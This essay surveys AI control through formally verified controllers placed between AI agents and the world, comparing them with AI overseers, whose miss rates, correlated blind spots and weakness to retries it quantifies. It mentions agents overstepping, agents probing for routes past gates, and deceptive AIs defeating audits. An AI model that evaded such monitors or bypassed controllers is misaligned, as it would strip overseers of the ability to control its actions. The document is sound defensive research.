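# Small formally verified controllers as a source of AI safety guarantees

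## Formal verification, controllers and the problem of trusting an AI overseer

A formally verified controller is a small program that decides which actions are carried out and has been mathematically proved to block any that would violate a specified safety property. Engineers write such programs for trains and aircraft. In the last few years, some AI safety researchers have proposed putting one between a powerful AI (here meaning a trained neural network) and everything the AI could affect. The AI could propose any action, but the controller would pass on only those that preserve the safety property. Nobody would need to trust the AI or a second AI set to watch it, whereas companies that run AI agents now increasingly rely on a second AI for oversight.

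### Why companies set an AI to watch an AI

An AI agent runs commands, edits files, sends messages and spends money with little human help. An overseer is a person, another AI or a program that checks those actions and can stop them. People are poor at this job. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent, which asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers worked in a dummy environment where nothing of their own could break, so people guarding their own files may do better. Still, ordinary users approve 97% of requests, which suggests that they don't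 read them carefully, even if most are harmless.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that referring more actions to a human can make a system less safe, because each request uses up some of the person's attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that long use of automation wears down the skills an overseer needs. Even without that loss, skill would become a problem as AIs improve, because a reviewer who could not have written a piece of code may not be able to tell what is wrong with it.

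The amount of material to read is another problem. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hack involving a swarm of AI agents. The agents left 1.2 million file fragments and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it. METR's small team used AIs for much of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000. METR warned that these AIs were often unreliable, and that its methods would not have worked if the AIs had been deceptive.

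Some AI overseers work well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that checks risky actions in up to two passes. A quick first pass gives only a verdict on each action, erring towards blocking it, and anything it flags goes to a slower second pass that reasons before deciding. The overseer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's own explanations, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the testers, and its performance did not decline as sessions went on. This is a large improvement on a tired human clicking "approve", and the case for formally verified controllers is compatible with that.

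The 89% figure comes from testing, and different tests give different results. Training produced the overseer just as it produced the agent, and nobody can work out from the overseer's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) how it will respond to a new action. Versions of this overseer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, about 6% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, 11% of the testers' commands, and 7% of the attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Because there were only 52 real cases, the usual 95% interval for the first rate runs from about 9% to 30%. More importantly, all four rates describe actions that somebody thought to collect, and an agent searching for a way past the overseer would not choose its actions at random from those collections.

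Making AI auditors more sensitive also makes them raise more false alarms. When Hall and Thompson allowed false alarms on 5% of innocent transcripts, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the cheating on tests but only about 80% of the cases in which an agent hid its abilities. They judge such auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet feasible for catching nearly every instance.

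One could add another AI to watch the overseer. Two overseers that each miss 17% of dangerous actions would together miss about 3% if their failures were independent (0.17 × 0.17 ≈ 0.03). But there are reasons to doubt that they would be. AIs that learned from similar data plausibly share blind spots, and METR noticed that one of its AI analysts would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors, lists as a core research gap that "the alignment of overseer AIs is itself unverified", at a time when developers already hand much of their internal oversight to AIs. Adding more overseers still leaves a trained AI at the top that people know only by its test results.

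### A proof about a few lines of code

Formal verification means proving, with a proof checked by computer, that a program meets its specification for every input the model allows. The terms are easiest to see at work in a program small enough to hold in the head. Suppose an agent may pay invoices, and the owner of the account wants it never to spend more than 100 dollars in total. A gate, which is a controller that admits or refuses each action the AI proposes, can enforce the limit:

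```
spent = 0
repeat forever:
    amount = whatever the AI proposes
    if amount >= 0 and spent + amount <= 100:
        pay(amount)
        spent = spent + amount
```

The specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must or must not do, is here that the sum of all payments never exceeds 100. To prove it one looks for an invariant: a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves, so that it is always true. The following one will do. *The variable `spent` equals the sum of the payments made so far, and it is at most 100.*

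At the start there have been no payments and `spent` is 0, so the condition holds. If it holds before a round of the loop, it also holds afterwards, whether the gate refuses or admits the proposal. If the gate refuses it, nothing changes. If the gate admits it, the payments and `spent` grow by the same amount, so they remain equal, and the test in the fourth line has already established that the new total is at most 100. The condition therefore holds after any number of rounds, regardless of how the AI picks its amounts.

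A reader can check that proof by eye. For longer programs, people write the proof in a formal language and run it through a proof checker, a program that checks each step, so no one has to trust the proof's author. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical. The physicist Max Tegmark builds on this difference in *Provably Safe AI*. A human writes the specification, an AI produces both the program and the proof, and the human needs only "a little proof checker" to know whether to accept them.

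Testing could not practically cover every input to the gate. If the computer stores amounts as ordinary 32-bit integers, three proposals in a row can take about 10²⁸ combinations of non-negative values, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need some 300 billion years. Testers have to sample, and the sample can miss failures. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which went through months of detailed evaluation but whose precautions users got around within a day of its release. The proof, by contrast, covers all 10²⁸ combinations, and all longer sequences, in two cases.

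A proof holds only within its model, the mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings that it assumes. The argument above treated amounts as whole numbers of any size, but on many machines a 32-bit integer that grows past 2,147,483,647 wraps round to a negative number. If the agent has already spent 60 dollars and proposes to pay 2,147,483,647, the sum comes out at about minus two billion. That is below the limit of 100, so the gate pays. Testing the same number as the first payment would not reveal the fault, because adding it to zero causes no wrapping and the gate refuses it. If the model includes 32-bit arithmetic, the proof fails at the faulty line. Rewriting the gate's check as `amount <= 100 - spent` repairs both the program and the proof.

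*The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues, 2025) credits formal verification with "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". The integer example shows how much that guarantee can depend on the assumptions.

### Controllers, and why nobody proves the AI itself

Most controllers govern machines. A thermostat, one of the simplest, turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. The program's text is enough to prove that whenever the sensor reads below 19, the heater has the signal to run. Proving that the room never falls below 17 requires a model of how fast the room loses heat, how strong the heater is and how accurate the sensor is. This second claim is about the room rather than the program, so an open window in January can make it false even when the program runs perfectly.

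Railway signals come closer to the use that AI safety researchers have in mind. Where two routes cross, the controller may turn one signal green only if the other is red and the track is clear. The invariant is that the two signals are never green together. It holds whatever order a dispatcher requests routes in, even if the requests are foolish or malicious. When the controller refuses a request, the signal stays red. This is the fallback, the simple, proved behaviour that takes over.

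Programs like these can be formally verified because engineers designed them for it. People sometimes object that formal verification runs into the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. A reply in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that engineers only need to verify programs designed for verification, not arbitrary ones. That seems right for a few hundred lines of control code, but it doesn't help with an AI, which nobody designed to be verified.

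Size is probably the lesser part of the difficulty in verifying an AI. A proof needs a property stated in terms that the program contains. The gate has a variable for the money spent, but nobody can yet write down what arrangement of an AI's weights amounts to deceiving a user, or to doing more than the owner meant. Training also adjusted those weights until the outputs scored well, without building them around an invariant. Researchers therefore have no designer's reasoning to follow in a proof and would have to work through the arithmetic of billions of numbers, with the cases multiplying along the way. They do prove things about small networks, typically that slight changes to an input leave the output unchanged, but this is a much narrower property than "never helps with a crime".

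Many properties that people would like an AI to have also cannot be proved because the AI does not have them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a competition that found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use. The document also says that proof methods are not yet practical for the behaviour of the most advanced AIs, but it includes the software around an AI, and measures for containing the AI, among the things people might verify.

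### What remains to be trusted

Every proof leaves a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but has not itself been proved. For the payment gate, this includes the 100-dollar limit, which may be wrong, and the `pay` function, which must move exactly the amount it receives. It also includes the proof checker, the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions, and the processor that runs them. Finally, it includes the assumption that the agent has no other route to the money, since the gate cannot stop an AI that has the account password. This assumption is the no-bypass condition, the condition that the AI can affect the world only through the controller.

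Moon and Varshney (2026) publish such a list in *Containment Verification* for a real program, the software layer through which an AI agent acts. Their proof has the same structure as the one above, an initial state and an inductive step, and they check it with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They still trust the policy they wrote, the definitions that connect their abstract description to the running program, the Dafny verifier and compiler, a small piece of connecting code, and the premise that every outside effect passes through the interface they described. The list does not include the AI, its training or its instructions.

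An AI overseer, by contrast, puts all of its own weights into the trusted base. Keeping those weights out is the main benefit of using a small verified controller instead. The items that remain in the trusted base are mundane but not necessarily safe. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system) that went undiscovered for nearly a decade, and their proof does not cover flaws at that level. But people can list the remaining items, inspect them one at a time, and sometimes formally verify one and remove it from the list.

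### The proposal and its origins

The proposal is to place a small controller between the AI and the world, so that no action takes effect unless the controller approves it, and to prove that the controller meets its specification whatever the AI proposes. To the extent that the specification captures safety, safety would depend on the trusted base and would still hold if the AI became more capable or turned out to have bad aims.

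Most of these ideas came from outside AI. In the 1970s, designers of secure computers worked on security kernels, small cores that had to handle every request for protected data and were meant to be simple enough to verify. Around 2000, control engineers developed the Simplex architecture, in which a simple trusted controller can take over from a complicated one. Moon and Varshney point to even simpler predecessors: control rods that drop into a nuclear reactor under gravity when active control fails, and relief valves that open at a set pressure regardless of what raised it.

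AI safety writers took up the idea seriously from 2023, when a paper by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for building AI systems on proofs. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues combined that paper and several related agendas into one framework, which they called "guaranteed safe AI". *Governable AI* (2025) proposed an external enforcement mechanism that does not assume the AI will behave well, built from cryptography, operating systems, trusted hardware and formal verification. The British government's research agency, ARIA, has a programme devoted to the wider goal, and its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* proposes using AI to speed up the mathematical modelling and proof, for uses such as balancing an energy grid. Moon and Varshney's program, a minimal agent framework called PocketFlow, is to their knowledge the first software of its kind to be verified deductively.

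## What it means for a guarantee not to depend on the AI

A safety guarantee does not depend on the AI if its theorem holds for every action the AI could output. The payment gate has such a guarantee. Its proof assumes only that the AI sends the gate a number, and nothing about the AI's training, motives or skill.

### A theorem about every possible output

Let *s* be the controller's state (for the payment gate, the total spent so far), *a* a proposed action, and next(*s*, *a*) the state after the controller has admitted or refused *a*. The main step in a proof by invariant is to show that, for every state *s* and action *a*, if the invariant holds in *s*, it also holds in next(*s*, *a*).

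The AI appears only as the variable *a*, which can take any value the interface can carry. The proof covers every sequence of actions, so it holds whether the AI chooses its amounts sensibly, at random, or after studying the gate's code for a year.

The standard way to express this in a proof tool is to treat the AI's output as arbitrary. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) verifies a controller for a car that drives itself within a lane. Any algorithm may request an acceleration, and the controller computes a safe one to pass on. In the proof, the request is a variable that can take any value between a minimum and a maximum, so engineers can replace the algorithm without redoing the proof. These limits are still a small assumption about the AI, because the proof does not cover requests outside them. A line of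 code that restricts every request to the permitted range would remove the assumption. Moon and Varshney's containment verification treats software agents similarly, representing the AI as a procedure that may return any action of the declared type.

Such a proof covers a whole family of decision-makers, as *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) points out, but it does not establish that a particular neural network belongs to the family. One could try to prove that the network always stays within the permitted range of actions. Alternatively, a program can check each action at run time, and only this approach gives a guarantee that still holds when the AI is changed. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on the second approach, which extracts a run-time check from a verified train controller and places it around an AI that is still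 learning.

The AI's quality still affects how much work gets done. *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes a gate for AI-written plans that is meant to work correctly regardless of the AI's competence, honesty or learning. Four AIs sent it 80 proposals, and no invalid change got through. Of the 40 proposals made while a plan was already under way, the gate admitted 24 and refused 16. A worse AI would presumably have had more proposals refused.

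### How this differs from other kinds of assurance

Verifying the network itself gives a theorem about one particular set of weights. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call this an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but the property to prove is only that small changes to a given image's pixels leave its label unchanged. The competition's vision transformers, which share their basic design with the AIs that write text, have only two or three layers because their proposers cut them down to make verification feasible. Eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

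Text makes the problem harder because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length, which *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes rules out checking them one by one. GPT-2, a small AI from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ inputs of just eight tokens. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses the whole of GPT-2, but only for tiny changes to the numbers that represent a given input. At one size of change, it could confirm for 40% of samples that the next token stayed the same. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify parts of such AIs layer by layer but say their tools do not yet scale to a full one.

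Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, get further by taking one prompt at a time. Their program explores the AI's possible responses, starting with the most probable, and a fixed checking program accepts or rejects each one. If the accepted responses so far have a total probability of 90% and the rejected ones 4%, the true chance of an acceptable response is between 90% and 96%. This works for AIs with up to 70 billion parameters, but the result applies only to one prompt and one set of weights, and someone has to recompute it when either changes. The results can also be unfavorable. For every AI and task they tried, the method established with 95% confidence that at least 42% of a class of adversarial prompts were risky.

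An AI overseer can judge things that nobody knows how to specify, but its assurance rests on error rates. Suppose one AI wrongly accepts 10% of bad items and another wrongly accepts 5%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which both are wrong together:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With independent errors the joint rate is 0.5%, but it can be as high as 5% if the better AI errs only where the other does. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 AIs judge true and false claims. Using one method of reading verdicts from the AIs' internal activity, they found an average correlation of 0.36 within a family of AIs and 0.26 across families. In the example, those correlations would give joint rates of about 2.9% and 2.2%. Choosing an overseer from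 another family would therefore help a little, but the joint rate would still be more than four times the 0.5% for independent errors. The problem may also get worse as AIs improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate AIs.

Even accurate error rates are not enough to determine how safe the combined system is, because refusing an action changes what the AI does next. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) constructs two systems with identical overseer error rates and identical behaviour when nothing blocks them. After a first refusal, one stops and the other attempts a new violation, a difference that no test of the unblocked AI can reveal. Ray also ran agents with and without an AI judge that could block their actions. The judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but in a paired comparison on 389 tasks, five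 attacks succeeded only when the judge was present. A theorem about every sequence of actions already covers whatever the AI does after a refusal.

Sandboxing comes closest to a verified controller. A sandbox confines a program to certain files, network connections and system functions, whatever the program attempts. If someone proved the sandbox's code correct, it would be a verified controller. Moon and Varshney rank ordinary sandboxes with testing because people have audited their code but not proved it correct. Sandboxes also tend to enforce coarser rules than verified controllers do. They can block an agent's access to a bank, but they do not usually track the total of its payments.

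Testing covers only a sample of cases, and developers have to repeat it whenever they retrain the AI. The theorem about the gate still holds after retraining, although it covers only the gate.

### The argument in six premises

To get from a theorem about a small program to safety around a powerful AI, one needs all of the following:

1. People can state the harm as a property that a program can enforce.
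2. The running code has that property.
3. Nothing goes around the program.
4. The model matches the world.
5. Meeting the specification amounts to safety.
6. The program permits enough useful work for people to adopt it.

Premises 1 to 5 together imply that the system is safe whatever the AI proposes. Premise 6 is what makes anyone safer in practice.

Without premise 1 there is nothing to prove. A gate can enforce "never spend more than 100 dollars", but nobody has a comparably precise statement of "never take part in a fraud". Even precise properties can cause problems when the AI proposes whole programs rather than single payments. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves that, for rules about what a program does when it runs, a gate that always reaches a decision and never admits an unsafe program must refuse some safe ones. Rules about a program's text, or about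 its behaviour within a fixed number of steps, can escape this limit. The limit counts against premise 6 rather than premise 1, because a gate that refuses too much can still be safe.

If premise 2 fails, the design is safe but the program may not be. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) describes a gate that checks the geometry produced by an AI-written program against approved measurements. As evidence for the gate, it reports that the gate rejected deliberately damaged versions of a reference program, passed tests of its logic and went through a code review. These checks are respectable engineering, but they mostly cover the kinds of fault that somebody thought to look for, and they might well have missed the payment gate's 32-bit fault.

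Without premise 3, the theorem remains true of the program but no longer limits what the AI can do. If the AI can reach the machinery directly with probability *p*, the chance of a violation is at least *p* times the rate at which it would choose a bad action, and nobody has a bound on that rate. Chang and Geng assume that their system gives the AI no direct route to the machinery. They test parts of the boundary but have no computer-checked proof that the surrounding code respects it.

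Chang and Geng's running example also illustrates premises 4 and 5. A father's flight is late on Thanksgiving, and an AI rearranges the family's afternoon. The new plan uses a driving time from before the rush hour, which makes one pickup physically impossible, and it silently leaves out Grandma. Their gate rejects the plan for both reasons. But if the gate's own travel times were out of date (a failure of premise 4), it could admit the impossible pickup, and its proof would still be valid. *Cognitive Admission Control* (2026) adds that whatever the gate checked must still be true when the action takes effect. For example, a railway track that was clear when checked may be occupied ten seconds later.

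The gate protects Grandma only because its designers included a rule that commitments may not silently disappear. If they had forgotten that rule, the gate would have met its specification and still left her stranded, which is a failure of premise 5. Chang and Geng explicitly do not claim that their system detects hazards its constraints omit.

A gate that refuses everything could satisfy the first five premises if its fallback is safe, but few people would keep using it. Gates that rely on an AI's judgement have this problem too. Ray calibrated 23 AI judges to miss at most 5% of violations, and every resulting rule blocked everything.

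Only premise 2 can be established entirely by proof, and a more capable AI could make some of the others more likely to fail. It might find an unguarded route, steer the machine into situations that the model describes badly, or discover a harmful action that the specification permits. Safety therefore still depends partly on the AI. An advocate can reply that people can examine account permissions, sensor accuracy and written rules without understanding the AI's weights. This seems a good reply for premise 3, because people can at least search for the routes. It is weaker for premise 5, because a capable AI might think of harms that the people who wrote the specification did not.

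### Retrying against a gate that can be wrong

The payment gate knows exactly how much it has paid out. Other gates have to rely on noisy sensors or statistical tests, and a small error rate for each action can then be misleading. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, give a simple example. Several actions are available, all of them unsafe. The gate judges each from a separate noisy measurement and wrongly admits it 5% of the time. The AI proposes one action after another until the gate admits one. If the errors are independent, the chance that the gate admits an unsafe action within *k* tries is

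1 − 0.95ᵏ

This is 40% for 10 tries and 92% for 50. The AI need not intend harm, since agents normally try something else after a refusal.

The chance of at least one error over repeated tries depends on how the errors are related. If the same noise affected every measurement equally, the chance would stay at 5% however often the AI tried. If the errors never coincided, it would rise by five percentage points with each try and reach certainty at 20. An error rate per action therefore gives no fixed bound once the AI can choose among many actions. The chance of an error also grows over long runs, even without retries. A formula of Ray's gives a 39% chance of at least one miss in 1,000 actions if 1% of an agent's actions are violations and an overseer independently misses 5% of those.

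Wan and colleagues fix this by certifying a whole set of actions at once. Before the gate reads the AI's proposal, it computes the set of all actions it would admit, and its designers bound the probability that this set contains any unsafe action. An action counts as unsafe here if the designers cannot certify that it respects the specification and leaves the fallback able to take over. To keep that probability at 5% in the example, the test of each action may err only about 0.5% of the time if there are 10 actions, and about 0.1% if there are 50. More generally, the gate tracks every situation its measurements have not ruled out and admits only actions that are acceptable in all of them.

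Their first theorem shows that, at any given step, the highest probability with which any AI can get an unsafe action executed equals the probability that the certified set contains one. The gate lets through only proposals from the set, so an AI can get an unsafe action executed only if the set contains one. An AI that knew the true situation and could see the set could pick an unsafe action whenever there was one, so some possible AI reaches the limit. Bounding the probability that the set contains an unsafe action is therefore necessary and sufficient for a limit on unsafe admissions that holds for every AI. It is not necessary for safety itself, because an action without a certificate may turn out to be harmless.

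The theorem also helps expose hidden dependence on the AI. If a gate skips its check when the AI reports high confidence, an AI can bypass the gate by always reporting high confidence. A less obvious case is a sensor-error estimate calibrated on runs with one AI. The estimate may not hold for another AI, which could take the machine into conditions where the errors are larger.

For a whole run of *T* steps, Wan and colleagues prove that

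probability of a violation ≤ Γ + (ε₁ + … + ε_T) + η

Γ is the probability that the true situation ever falls outside the set the gate treats as possible. Each ε is the probability that the gate's calculation at that step admits something it should have excluded. The last term, η, is the remaining risk in the design, for example that the fallback does not work as the model predicts. The bound holds for every AI, including one that somebody swaps in halfway through.

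If the gate's calculation is deterministic and correct, every ε is zero. Formal verification can remove this part of the risk. With Γ at 1% and η at 0.1%, such a gate would violate its specification in at most 1.1% of runs. If its calculation instead had a 0.01% chance of error at each step, a run of 1,000 steps would add 10 percentage points to that bound. Proving the code correct does not reduce Γ or η, which depend on the sensors, the model and the fallback. In the classic Simplex architecture, where the controller knows the state exactly and receives one proposal at a time, only η remains.

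### When two situations look alike

Suppose a delivery robot's scanner cannot distinguish an open doorway from a closed glass door. Driving on is safe only if the doorway is open. The gate receives the same readings in both cases, so if it admits "drive on" 95% of the time when the doorway is open, it must admit that command just as often when the glass door is closed.

Wan and colleagues' second theorem generalises this to readings that differ somewhat:

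α + β + δ ≥ 1

In the example, α is a bound on the probability that the gate's certified set contains an unsafe action when the glass door is closed, and β is the probability that the gate refuses to let the robot through when the doorway is open. The quantity δ measures how well the readings separate the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). A gate with α at 1% and β at 5% needs a δ of at least 0.94. The same limit applies to any algorithm, person or AI that has only these readings. An AI overseer may do better in practice, but only by using information that the gate does not have.

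Taking more readings helps only if they differ between the two situations. Even then it may not be enough, according to the companion paper, *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (2026). Suppose an action's safety depends on the sum of two quantities, and the sensors measure only one. More data can make it ever easier to distinguish two situations in which the measured quantity differs, but in the paper's setting no amount of data will certify the action, because the other quantity could still be anything.

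Designers can deal with the ambiguity by keeping glass doors out of the building, but safety then depends on the model's assumption that there are none. They can also have the robot move slowly enough that hitting glass would be harmless, or have it stop and wait for help, though either would reduce the useful work it does. The same ambiguity arises with software agents. A payment request from an account's owner may be identical to one from a thief with the owner's password, so a gate that sees only the request can't reliably pay one and refuse the other. It can still cap total spending at 100 dollars, which limits the loss in either case.

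## The forms the program can take, with a braking example

When the payment gate refuses a payment, the money stays where it is. Refusing a command from an AI driving a car is harder, because something still has to decide what the car does next. Controllers differ mainly in how they handle this. A *switch* transfers control from the AI to a proved fallback. A *filter* leaves the AI in control but blocks or alters individual actions. A *checker* accepts an action only if the AI sends evidence that the action is safe. A *replacement* does the whole job itself, so no AI is involved while the machine runs.

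All four rely on the machine responding as the model predicts. They differ in what else people must trust:

| Form | What else must be right |
|---|---|
| Switch | The fallback, the calculation of where it can still recover, and the measurements of the machine's state |
| Filter | The set of safe states, the calculation of the substitute action, and the measurements |
| Checker | The argument that the evidence implies safety, the sensors that produce the evidence, and the response to a rejected action |
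| Replacement | The whole program that does the job, and the measurements |

### The braking rule

Suppose a car is driving at *v* = 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at *b* = 5 m/s², and an AI may ask it to accelerate at *A* = 2 m/s². A controller checks the request every *ε* = 0.1 seconds. Platzer (2012), in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, gives a rule for this situation, with a stop light as the obstacle. Rearranged, it lets the car accelerate only if the distance *d* to the obstacle satisfies

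d ≥ v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The term v²/2b is the distance the car needs to stop from its present speed, here 400/10 = 40 m. The rest of the formula allows for the tenth of a second before the next check. In that time the accelerating car covers εv + Aε²/2 = 2.01 m and reaches 20.2 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 40.80 m, which is 0.80 m more than before. This extra braking distance always equals A/b times the distance covered while accelerating, so the formula multiplies the 2.01 m by 1 + A/b = 1.4 to include both. The total is 40 + 2.81 = 42.81 m.

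*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* has the same rule for a train, written as the distance covered in one interval plus the braking distance from the higher speed reached in that interval. The proof, which comes later, uses the invariant that the car always has room to stop.

At 45 m the rule lets the car accelerate, but only for one interval. A tenth of a second later the car is 42.99 m from the obstacle and moving at 20.2 m/s, and the rule requires 43.65 m. A simpler controller that required only the current stopping distance would let the car accelerate when it was 40.5 m from the obstacle. Even if the car braked at the next check, it would hit the obstacle at nearly 5 m/s.

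Platzer's printed test has the sign of the distance reversed, so a car that followed it exactly could never accelerate. The printed theorem is still true, because a car that starts with room to stop and only brakes cannot run the light.

The car needs a smaller gap if the obstacle is moving. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* adds to the gap the distance that a car in front would still cover in its hardest possible stop. If that car is also travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s², it needs 25 m to stop, so the car behind can accelerate if the gap is at least 17.8 m.

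### Switching to a fallback

*GURU* (2026), a design for supervising a hierarchy of AI agents, traces the switch to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. The AI normally drives. A monitor watches the machine's state and hands control to the fallback before the machine leaves the recovery region, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep it safe. Supervising an unproved component while it runs is called runtime assurance, a wider practice that includes filters as well as switches. Engineers have since used runtime assurance in flight control and spacecraft.

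For the car, the fallback is to brake at 5 m/s², and the recovery region is every combination of speed and distance that leaves room to stop. At 45 m from the obstacle, the switch forwards the AI's request to accelerate. At 42 m, it takes control from the AI and brakes, and the car stops 2 m short of the obstacle. In one version of their driving controller, Selvaraj and colleagues write this decision as a single line that uses the request if it passes the test and otherwise brakes as hard as possible.

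The designer must also decide when the AI gets control back. After 1.2 seconds of braking from 42 m, the car is doing 14 m/s with 21.6 m to go, and the rule would let it accelerate again, but only for a tenth of a second before it had to brake. To avoid such lurching, designers usually require a larger margin for returning control than for taking it away.

A switch needs a fallback that it can always reach in time. A car can fall back on stopping, since it is usually safe once stationary, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose complex main controller runs beside a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The second controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design. It has to differ from the main controller to be useful. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points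 out that ordinary duplication remains vulnerable to design faults, because every copy shares them.

The fallback also limits how much freedom the AI can have. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that a switch can be only as permissive as the region its designers can certify. Suppose the car's engineers can guarantee braking at only 4 m/s², although the brakes usually achieve 5. The rule then requires 53 m instead of 42.8 m, and the AI loses control 10 m earlier than it needs to. Jäger and colleagues give the program several fallbacks and let it choose among them based on the circumstances, which enlarges the region where the AI may drive.

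### A pendulum and a rover

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built this arrangement around two small neural networks. One balances a Furuta pendulum, a rod that stays upright only if a motor keeps swinging the horizontal arm beneath it. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides one computer into several, keeps two systems isolated on a single chip. The AI runs on Linux in one system. The other contains the fallback and the monitor, and only that system can access the sensors and the motor. The AI receives the pendulum's state as a message and sends back a proposed motor command.

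The monitor combines four measurements (the angles of the rod and the arm, and how fast each is changing) into one number, xᵀPx. Here x is the list of measurements and P is a fixed matrix, chosen so that the fallback should be able to recover whenever the number is below 1. The fallback takes over when the number reaches 1, and the AI regains control only when the number falls below 0.1. The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and also checks for late answers from the AI. The slowest of 10,000 round trips took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available, so late answers were a real possibility.

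When somebody gave the rod a strong push, the AI began to lose its balance. The fallback took over as intended, brought the rod back near upright, and returned control to the AI. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the design. The monitor checks only the present state, so one bad command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. A sound design would test the predicted next state, as the braking rule does with its extra 2.81 m. They left the prediction out because computing time was short, their estimate of the recovery region was cautious, and the problem never arose in their experiments. They also simulated states at the edge of the region, varying the pendulum's parameters by 5%, and the fallback recovered from every state they sampled. They note that such sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

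The second machine is a wheeled rover that drives itself down a corridor about 20 m long. Its safety program ignores the camera and uses only a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. As the rover nears an obstacle, the program caps its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stops it until a person allows it to continue. The speed caps make the program a filter, since the AI keeps steering. When a cardboard box landed in front of the rover, the program ordered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. In another run, a simulated attacker doubled the AI's speed commands. The program capped them near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop.

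Nesti and colleagues set the rover's stopping distances by experiment, driving it toward obstacles at close to its top speed of 3 m/s. They made the side distances smaller because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor 2 m wide. The work shows that the arrangement is practical on modest hardware, but they describe individual runs and do not report formally verifying either safety program.

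### Filtering single actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) call their filter a shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They compute it in advance from the specification and a simplified model of the surroundings, by treating safety as a game. In each round, the surroundings make any move the model allows, and the machine responds. A state is winning if the machine can stay safe forever from there, whatever the surroundings do. The shield allows an action only if it leads to another winning state.

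One way to find the winning states is to start with every state that is not yet a disaster and delete those from which the surroundings can force one. The next step is to delete any remaining states that lead unavoidably to a deleted state, and to repeat this until nothing changes. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before it reaches the edge. Likewise, a car doing 20 m/s at 39 m from an obstacle is already in a losing state, although it has not hit anything yet.

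A shield can give the AI a list of safe actions before it chooses, or correct its choice afterwards. Both versions are meant to interfere as little as possible. At 45 m, a shield would allow the AI to accelerate. At 42 m, it would forbid full acceleration but allow the car to hold its speed, since the car would cover 2 m before the next check and still have the 40 m it needs to stop. A filter that picks the nearest safe action would therefore change the AI's +2 m/s² to 0, whereas the switch would brake at once. A tenth of a second later, the filter would also have to brake at full strength.

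*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* compares a fallback with a shield on the same AI, which could brake, hold its speed or accelerate. The AI had rarely met an emergency stop in training. When the car in front made one, the AI on its own crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulated runs, all of which began with enough room to avoid a crash. With either the fallback or the shield, it never crashed. The two versions earned the same average driving score, although the one with the shield held its speed in 6.3% of time steps and the one with the fallback never did. In this case, having a run-time check mattered far more than which kind it was, though with only three actions, there were few alternatives to choose from.

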